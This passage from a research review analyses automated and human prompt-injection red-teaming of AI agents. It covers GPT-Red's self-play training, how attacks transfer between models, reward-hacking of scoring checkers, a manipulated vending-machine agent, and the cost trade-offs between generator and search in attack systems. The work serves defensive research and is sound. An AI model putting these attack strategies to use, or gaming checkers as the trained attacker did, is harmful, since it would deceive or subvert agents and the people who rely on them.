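The prize money comes to less than $5 per successful attack. That excludes the cost of running the models, the work of building the scenarios and the time of participants who won little or nothing. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the human baseline mostly reflects a few dozen persistent attackers. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, which means people kept finding working attacks at about the same rate.

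### Which human attacks transferred

The organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine per combination of model and scenario, and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken a robust model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

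This suggests that a tester can get more reusable attacks from a hard target, although each one takes many more attempts to find. However, participants could develop an attack on easier models before trying it on Opus, so some of the 44 may have transferred well because participants had chosen attacks that already worked elsewhere. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the model where they had first succeeded, so a single success does not show that an attack is reliable.

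One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation. Together, the attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Rule libraries are meant to allow this kind of reuse, which the participant achieved with a single template.

### What GPT-Red can see and change

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker with a similarly limited role. For indirect prompt injection, it can edit one tool response or a few unprotected files that the target will read during its task. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it will alter. The researchers choose the injection point in advance, so GPT-Red, unlike MUZZLE, doesn't have to search for one.

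GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal, where it can write files and run programs. The other sends a draft attack to the target, which the researchers call the defender. The software inserts the draft in the chosen place, runs the defender from there and returns the result. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and try again. To use less of its limited context, it can also write a program that tests many variants at once.

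Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but GPT-Red gets more information than most outside attackers would. It sometimes gets the defender's whole run, and it often gets token log-likelihoods, which show how probable each token of the defender's output was. These can reveal progress even when every attempt fails. For example, if a revision raises the log-likelihood of the harmful action from −9 to −4, the action's probability rises from about 0.01% to 1.8%. Both versions of the attack will almost certainly fail, but the increase shows that the revision helped.

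The researchers separately tested whether sequential queries help, using an attacker with no special training that tried to make a defender break its developer's instructions. One version revised its attack after each response, and the other made the same number of independent attempts. Revising worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

### How self-play works

AdvAgent's generator learned from a fixed set of attempts on one target, whereas GPT-Red learns by self-play. Its attacker and defenders train against each other, and both improve.

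Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as a web search or a coding job, along with a defender, a place to insert the attack and a harmful goal. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender until it settles on one or runs out of time, then submits one final attack. The software discards the test runs, checks that the final attack stays within the limits on what the attacker may change, and inserts it. The defender continues its task from that point. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their rewards.

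The rewards vary between environments. For indirect prompt injection, a simplified version looks like this:

| Outcome | GPT-Red's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The defender carries out the attack | 1 | 0 |
| The defender ignores the attack and finishes the user's task | 0 | 1 |
| The defender ignores the attack but doesn't finish the task | 0 | 0 |

GPT-Red also gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. The last row discourages the defender from protecting itself by refusing to work. NAAMSE's tests with legitimate requests are meant to expose the same problem.

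In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a kind of attack that worked, then dipped as the defender learned to resist it. Simple commands to override earlier instructions appeared early, while text that imitates the defender's own reasoning appeared only later. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just switching from one attack to the next and forgetting the old ones.

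The researchers also trained some defenders against fixed attackers, either an ordinary prompted model or the same kind of model with query access, and others by self-play. The self-play defenders improved fastest and ended up the most robust on separate tests.

An attacker trained this much also learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one example, the defender was told not to print emojis, symbols or pictograms, and the checking program counted Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won by asking for an answer in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common. They use programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, but no filter will catch every loophole, so some of the training teaches the attacker to beat the checker.

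### One defender or many

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Once one strategy works well, the attacker uses it more and tries alternatives less, so it stops learning whether they would have worked.

A varied group of defenders changes what pays. In this invented example, each of three strategies works well against only one defender:

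| Attacker's approach | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strategy A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Always strategy B | 10% | 90% | 10% | 37% |
| Always strategy C | 10% | 10% | 90% | 37% |
| Query the defender, then choose | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If defender 1 is the only opponent, always using strategy A works as well as the flexible approach, so the attacker gains nothing by learning B or C. Against all three defenders, it gets much more reward by finding out which kind it faces.

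To check whether this happens, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which shows that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each defender. Poor transfer makes an individual attack less useful, but here it is a sign of an adaptable attacker, which can use its skill at probing on a new target even when its earlier attacks fail there.

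### Training at full scale

The final GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. It trained against a group of earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, in environments that the researchers converted from existing training tasks. The environments cover browsing, email and calendars, general tool calls, coding, and chat requests for forbidden content. Some use images. For example, a computer-use defender works from screenshots, and GPT-Red can replace one region of a web page, such as an advert, with a picture it makes using an image generator.

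The whole run used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published reinforcement-learning run for safety.

### Comparison with people

OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios, which had not been part of GPT-Red's training, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without seeing the target's response, and substantially better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did best, succeeding in 84% of scenarios compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that announced the system.

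The 13% is probably the success rate of individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe it as an average attack success rate, and say that they removed each human attack from the data and had a model write a new one. It can't be the share of scenarios in which people ever broke GPT-5.1, because the organisers' collection contains 109 successful attacks on that model, with at most nine per scenario, so people must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. People had written many of the human attacks for other models, whereas GPT-Red could refine each of its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting it.

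This makes the gap between 84% and 13% a poor measure of skill. GPT-5.5 with query access is a fairer baseline, because it has the same opportunity to revise and differs mainly in its training. GPT-Red beat it when both made the same number of queries, and tended to make more queries. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

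A second experiment compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 by the number of tokens each used. Both had to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten new scenarios. They could choose the order of the scenarios and carry lessons from one to the next. Over three runs each, both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, so GPT-Red's special training added little there. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder scenarios.

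GPT-Red also attacked a working agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent its attack to the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training data for new models. GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks, and later tests show a large improvement over GPT-5.1:

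| Test | Earlier result | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated reasoning, share of attacks resisted | 5.2% (GPT-5.1) | 95.9% |
| GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios, average success per attempt | Higher for every earlier model tested, from GPT-5.3 on | Below 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition | Successful on the models of 2025 | None succeeded |

The last result shows that the old human attacks no longer work on GPT-5.6. It does not show that people cannot break the model, since an attacker today would write new attacks for it. The same caution applies to the 4%. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained against GPT-Red. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the test but had not yet trained against it. As AgentVigil's second search showed, a renewed attack can undo much of a defence's apparent benefit.

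Attacks succeeded more often in harder tests. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area and all the agentic coding tasks. The model resisted from just over half to 89% of the attacks in these sets, although labelling errors make a perfect score impossible in some.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from GPT-Red itself. OpenAI had used weaker versions of the attacker to train several earlier models, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues do not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without the attacks, which would have settled the question. The smaller self-play experiments are evidence that the attacks helped. OpenAI also reports that the model's normal capabilities did not suffer, which makes it less likely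 that GPT-5.6 became safer just by doing less.

There is little evidence about GPT-Red's success against GUI agents. Wallace and colleagues describe the competition data they used as attacks on function calls, and say that GPT-Red has had less training with images and multi-turn conversations. The targets they name are all OpenAI models, so its success against other developers' agents is unknown. OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and the copy of the competition, and it keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

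### Who can afford such an attacker

In the cost formula, GPT-Red has by far the highest F of any system discussed so far, though OpenAI has not published the amount. If it were $10 million, an audit that needed 100 successful attacks would cost $100,000 per attack in training, plus the cost of running the targets. Spread over a million successful attacks, training would add only $10 to each. A company that trains its next model on the attacks can use a million of them, but an outside tester almost never can.

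The investment also loses value as new models learn to resist GPT-Red, which raises k. At a success rate below 4%, each success on the competition's scenarios takes more than 25 attempts on average, and each attempt can include many test queries. To keep finding weaknesses, OpenAI has to train a stronger attacker, and it plans to do so for future models. F is therefore a recurring expense, like the discovery phase of a rule library but far larger.

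In return, OpenAI gets an attacker that is adaptable in every sense used so far. GPT-Red adjusts to refusals within a run and works on tasks outside its training, and its skill carries over to other OpenAI models. Smaller testers can get part of this benefit from query access alone, which substantially improved an untrained GPT-5.5.

### How robust current models are

The results for GPT-5.6 differ sharply by type of attack. In a direct prompt injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model's updated system card shows higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content than for direct injections.

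The gap persists in a later model. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which show 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. If these are rates per attack, indirect attacks succeed 2.87% of the time, almost 300 times as often as direct ones. If each attack also has the same, independent chance of success, 24 indirect attacks would give an even chance of at least one success. Real cases vary, but 97% robustness is not high for an agent that reads thousands of web pages and emails.

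Anthropic's models have improved too. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, which gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. If the rates are shares of all attempts, they average 0.8 successes per scenario for Fable 5 and 4.2 for Opus 4.8. Those successes could be spread across many scenarios or concentrated in a few, and the risk to users would be very different in each case.

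Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result up to June 2026 on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. These results can't show how Anthropic's models compare with OpenAI's, because the attackers, tasks and attempt budgets differ.

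They also predate the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Older results may not hold for either model, because the *RedTeamCUA* results showed that a new model is not always harder to attack.

Testing such models with a large attempt budget is expensive for outsiders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. Suppose each step of a GUI task adds 2,000 tokens and the agent resends the whole history at each step. A 30-step run then processes 930,000 input tokens, which cost $7.44. Making 200 attempts at one scenario would cost about $1,500, and doing so for 129 scenarios, the number Anthropic used for Opus 5's browser agent, would cost about $192,000. Discounts for repeated input would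 lower this total, as would runs that stop early, but the agent's output and the attacker's own model would add to it.

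## Whether the limit lies in the generator or the search

A tester with a fixed budget can spend it on a stronger generator, the model that writes the attacks, or on more and better-directed attempts. Extra attempts are wasted if the generator can't write an attack that works, but if it can and rarely does, a better search will find those attacks in fewer runs.

### Separating the two

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes automated attacks as a loop that proposes candidates, scores them and updates its state. The generator proposes each candidate, a text q, with probability G(q | h), where h is its input, which can include the case, earlier attempts and stored rules. The search handles the other steps, choosing what goes into h, how many candidates to draw, which ones to run and when to stop.

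Let A(G, S, B) be the attack success rate of generator G and search S with a budget B per case. Then

effect of the search = A(G, S₂, B) − A(G, S₁, B)

effect of the generator = A(G₂, S, B) − A(G₁, S, B)

Each line changes one thing and keeps the budget equal. The budget B must be measured in cost, not in number of attempts, because some attempts cost more than others. If the one-off cost F is spread over N cases, then in the earlier symbols a per-case budget of B covers (B − F/N)/(g + v + j) attempts per case.

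The two effects can also depend on each other, as in this invented example:

| | Independent attempts | Revision after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | 20% | 25% |
| Strong generator | 40% | 70% |

The strongest combination scores 50 points higher than the weakest. Revision accounts for five of those points if the tester adds it before upgrading the generator and 30 if the tester adds it afterward, because a weak model makes little use of feedback. To find what limits the system, the tester therefore needs all four results, for each generator with and without revision.

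### What more attempts can do

If each attempt has the same chance p, at least one of m independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. As the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed, real success rates rise more slowly because some cases are harder than others. Suppose p is 20% on half the cases and 0.2% on the other half, so that the average is 10.1%:

| Attempts per case | Every case at 10.1% | Half at 20%, half at 0.2% |
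|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 66% | 46% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 59% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 93% |

After ten attempts, the attacker has broken most of the easy cases, and nearly all further attempts go to the hard ones. If the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is zero on a case, no number of attempts will break it.

Feedback helps by raising p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from one attempt to the next. The chance of at least one success in m attempts becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ). On a hard case where p starts at 0.2%, ten independent attempts succeed 2% of the time. If feedback from each failure multiplies p by 1.5, ten attempts succeed 21% of the time. Matching that without feedback would take about 116 attempts. Feedback adds much less on the easy cases, since ten independent attempts already break 89% of them.

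### Evidence that search matters

In the GPT-Red experiment where revised attacks beat independent ones, the same frozen model wrote both kinds, so the gain came from the search. Wallace and colleagues describe the two methods as using equal compute, but they plot the results by number of queries to the defender. An attacker that revises must also process its earlier attempts, so it may have used more compute per query.

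A search can also miss attacks that its generator can write. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test on Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke 40% of the scenarios. The attacker broke 64% when it was restricted to one technique, which disguises the structure of the planted text. If the model and the budget were the same both times, the unrestricted attacker could have written those attacks too, but its search used the attempts on other attacks.

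AutoPI uses one model, Qwen3.6-35B, to write every attack, so its search strategies can be compared. Rewriting a strong seed succeeds in fewer attempts, while a sweep through a published list of techniques finds more ways to break the target. With the sweep, AutoPI found successful attacks for over 90% of the techniques on AgentDojo, and none of the other attackers exceeded 65%. Damianakis and Psounis report a similar result from another system, ASPIRE. Its success rate was similar whether it only refined known attacks (45.5%) or only explored (40.0%), but exploring found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 24 for refining.

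### Evidence that the generator matters

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, in which the attacker tried to get a chat model to answer forbidden requests. They fine-tuned 22 open models not to refuse to write attacks, then ran each with PAIR, TAP and two other search methods, with up to 25 attempts per request.

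They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro and defined the gap between attacker and target as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]

For most targets, the logit of the success rate rose roughly linearly with δ. The median line across targets was

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

Against a target that scores 60%, this line predicts success rates of 10%, 18% and 31% for attackers that score 40%, 50% and 60%, respectively. If all requests were equally hard and all attempts independent, the weakest attacker would need about 88 attempts to have the same chance of success as the strongest has in 25. Since requests differ in difficulty, it would need more. At $2 per rollout, the 63 extra attempts could cost up to $126 per case, so a tester of GUI agents would usually do better to pay for the stronger model, if the relationship holds for agents.

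Capability doesn't fully expline which attacks succeed. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predict, probably because of heavy safety training. MMLU-Pro is also only a stand-in for skill at attacking. The attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on its social-science questions than with their scores on science and mathematics, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be the relevant skill.

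In the main experiment, each attacker also judged its own attempts, so a stronger model improved both the generator and part of the search. To separate the two, Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed generators, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and changed only the judge. The success rate over 25 attempts barely changed. A better judge helped only when the tester could keep a single attack, because it picked a better one. This suggests that scoring attacks well matters less than writing them well. However, both generators were small, and a stronger one might have made more use of good feedback.

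Training changes the generator more directly. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier attackers trained by reinforcement learning found no successful attacks on frontier models, so they received no reward and learned nothing. The paper's own attacker trains on a series of increasingly robust targets, so it can earn rewards on the easier ones first. A search limited to the hardest target cannot improve this way when p is close to zero.

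### AgenticRed: evolving the whole procedure

Most systems search for attacks using a procedure that people designed, but *AgenticRed* searches for the procedure itself. It starts with an archive of two hand-designed red-teaming systems and their success rates. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes several new systems as programs. The system that does best in a quick test on a few requests then gets a full test and joins the archive. The programs can query the target and the judge, and check a record of prompts that have already failed.

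A smaller model inside each program writes the attacks and stays the same throughout. It was Mixtral-8x7B against the two Llama targets, and Qwen3-8B against itself. These are the success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of forbidden requests:

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, from the starting archive | 4% | 14% | 58% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which reuses learned strategies | 36% | 62% | 83% |
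| Adversarial Reasoning | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| Best evolved system | 96% | 98% | 100% |

A small generator went from 4% to 96% on one target under a new procedure. This is weaker evidence that the limit lies in the search than it first appears, because GPT-5 wrote the procedure, including the instructions to the small model. Some of GPT-5's knowledge of how to attack therefore reached the generator through the program.

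The judge may also have inflated the rates. In a comparison with human ratings, it counted a quarter of the failures as successes, and the evolved programs could query it until it approved an attack. StrongREJECT, a second judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 by how far they fulfil the request, gave the evolved systems 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85. AutoDAN-Turbo scored 0.12 and 0.23 on the two Llama models, so AgenticRed still leads under the second judge, though its scores are no longer near-perfect.

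### L2C: editing the workflow during a case

AgenticRed produces one procedure for all cases. *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces L2C, which changes the procedure while it works on a case. L2C divides the work among several agents with different roles and stores the arrangement as a graph, which sets the order of the steps and what information each agent receives. After each failed attempt, a controller model reads the record and can continue unchanged, rewrite an agent's instructions, reorganise the agents, or lock the graph to avoid using more tokens on edits. For example, if one agent's review never reached the agent that writes the attack, the controller can add a link between them.

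Xing and colleagues ran seven methods with three different models doing the agents' work. Each method could use up to eight million tokens per case, counting the attacker, the target and the judge. The table shows five of the methods against GPT-5.4, with the last two columns for Mixtral:

| Method | ASR, Qwen3.5-4B | ASR, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | ASR, Mixtral-8x7B | Tokens per case | Target queries per case |
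|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 51.5% | 57.2% | 59.0% | 2.85 million | 21.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 60.5% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 4.65 million | 18.2 |
| AgenticRed | 66.5% | 73.4% | 75.5% | 6.20 million | 13.2 |
| EvoSynth, which evolves attack programs | 67.0% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 5.85 million | 12.4 |
| L2C | 71.5% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 3.75 million | 8.8 |

This is close to the right test because it varies both the model and the procedure. Replacing Qwen with Mixtral adds 6.5 to 9.5 points, depending on the procedure. Replacing PAIR with L2C adds 19 to 20 points, whichever model is used, so the procedure matters more than the model over this range.

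The range of models is narrow, though, and L2C uses one that PAIR lacks, a fine-tuned Mixtral-8x22B controller that helps design the attack by writing the agents' instructions. PAIR also had the same token allowance as L2C but often left part of it unused. Against the other target, Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR failed in 31.5% of cases, yet 90% of its cases used at most 5.4 million tokens. At least two thirds of its failures therefore left 2.6 million tokens or more unused, which a tester could have used for a fresh start.

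L2C's token savings are more convincing than its gain in success rate. It beat EvoSynth by 1.4 to 4.5 points across six combinations of model and target, but the standard error of such a difference is almost three points if all 477 runs per method are independent. It also used 36% to 37% fewer tokens. L2C needed 2.40 million tokens per case to reach a 75% success rate on Llama. AutoRedTeamer needed the next fewest, 3.30 million, and PAIR never reached 75%.

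The ablations use Mixtral as the worker and Llama as the target:

| Version of L2C | ASR | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.5% | 3.35 million |
| No locking | 84.3% | 4.25 million |
| Controller sees only the outcome, not the agents' records | 81.5% | 4.40 million |
| Controller can rewrite instructions but not reorganise | 80.2% | 3.90 million |
| No editing after the start | 77.8% | 4.15 million |
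| Untrained controller | 75.0% | 4.85 million |

PAIR reached 68.5% in the same setting, so L2C had more than half of its 16-point lead over PAIR without any editing. Editing with an untrained controller did worse than no editing. Adapting the search during a case helps only if the controller makes good decisions, and L2C's controller needed training to do that.

Training L2C took 12.4 billion tokens and 18.5 GPU-hours, which the savings above leave out. Spread over the 477 test runs, the tokens come to 26 million per run, almost eight times what L2C used during the run itself. AgenticRed and EvoSynth needed even more preparation, but AutoRedTeamer needed only 6.8 billion tokens. L2C uses fewer tokens per case than AutoRedTeamer, but it would have to work through about 11,200 cases to make up the difference. Its total would always be higher than PAIR's, because PAIR needs no preparation and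 uses fewer tokens per case.

Xing and colleagues tested only chat models, where the target accounts for about 3% of the tokens. For a GUI agent, the number of queries would affect the cost far more. If the query counts stayed the same and each rollout cost $2, L2C's 8.8 queries would cost about $18 per case and PAIR's 21.6 about $43.

### Why most comparisons can't settle it

Damianakis and Psounis give each attacker the same amount of compute, rather than the same number of attempts as many papers do, because one attempt takes between 0.6 and 14.5 GPU-seconds depending on the attacker. With equal attempts, the attacker that uses the most compute would get 24 times as much as the one that uses the least. However, they never change the generator in AutoPI, so their results can't show how much a stronger one would add.

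The mismatch matters less when the target is expensive to run. In the tests of SIR on Claude Opus 4.8, writing an attack cost $0.02 and running the agent cost $5, so a generator 24 times as expensive would raise the cost of an attempt by only 9%. An equal number of attempts is therefore a reasonable basis for comparison when the target is an expensive agent, but a poor one when it is a chatbot.

Some papers leave failed attacks out of their average query counts. *SceneJail* (2026), which attacks multimodal chat models through video scenes, allows 25 queries per request and reports an average of 2.51 for one version of its attack. That average covers only the requests on which the attack succeeded. If it succeeded on 80% of requests and used all 25 queries on the rest, the attack would average 8.8 queries per success.

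Other comparisons change the generator along with the search. Crescendo, which builds up an attack over several turns, originally looked very strong. Panfilov and colleagues found that it did worse overall than PAIR and TAP with the same attackers and number of queries, and they attribute its earlier success to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. In the Genesis experiments, the attacker changed whenever the target model did. The GPT-Red comparison comes closer to separating the two effects. It first adds query access to GPT-5.5, then replaces GPT-5.5 with a trained attacker that has the same access. Both steps helped, but the budget did not include the training.

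In some systems, one model both directs the search and writes the attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a system that keeps a ranking of its best attacks. A language model diagnoses the failures, decides whether to revise an attack, combine several or change strategy, and writes the next text. *AutoDojo* argues that this is why a small budget is enough. A stronger model would improve both the decisions and the writing, so a tester would need separate models for the two jobs to tell which improvement mattered.

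A tester of GUI agents could run all four combinations from the invented example. With 100 cases, ten attempts per case and $2 per rollout, this would cost up to $8,000, plus the cost of writing the attacks. If success rates were near 50%, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 390 cases and up to $31,000, although using the same cases for every combination could reduce the number needed.

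### Where a rule library belongs

The discovery phase searches for a library of rules, which then becomes part of the generator's input. In the notation above, if the search finds a set of rules r, the generator then samples from G(q | h, r). The generator's weights haven't changed, but its first attempt is more likely to succeed.

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) is an extreme case of this division. Its attacker learns strategies offline from the outcomes of earlier attacks, then freezes them. In the test, it runs the target once per case and gets no feedback. Anyone who looked only at the test would credit the generator with all of the success, although earlier search supplied the strategies.

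PIMiner also builds its strategy library on a training target before the test, then reuses it unchanged. Damianakis and Psounis count building the library against PIMiner's budget, which leaves it fewer attempts in the test.

Comparing a generator with and without rules, as EVA does with its unaided model, is therefore fair only if the generator without rules gets the discovery runs as extra attempts on the test cases. SIR's discovery phase on Opus 4.8 took roughly 436 runs. With 50 new cases, that would allow about nine extra attempts on each, which might find as many successes as the rules do. With 1,000 cases, it would allow less than half an attempt on each, and the library would be much harder to beat.
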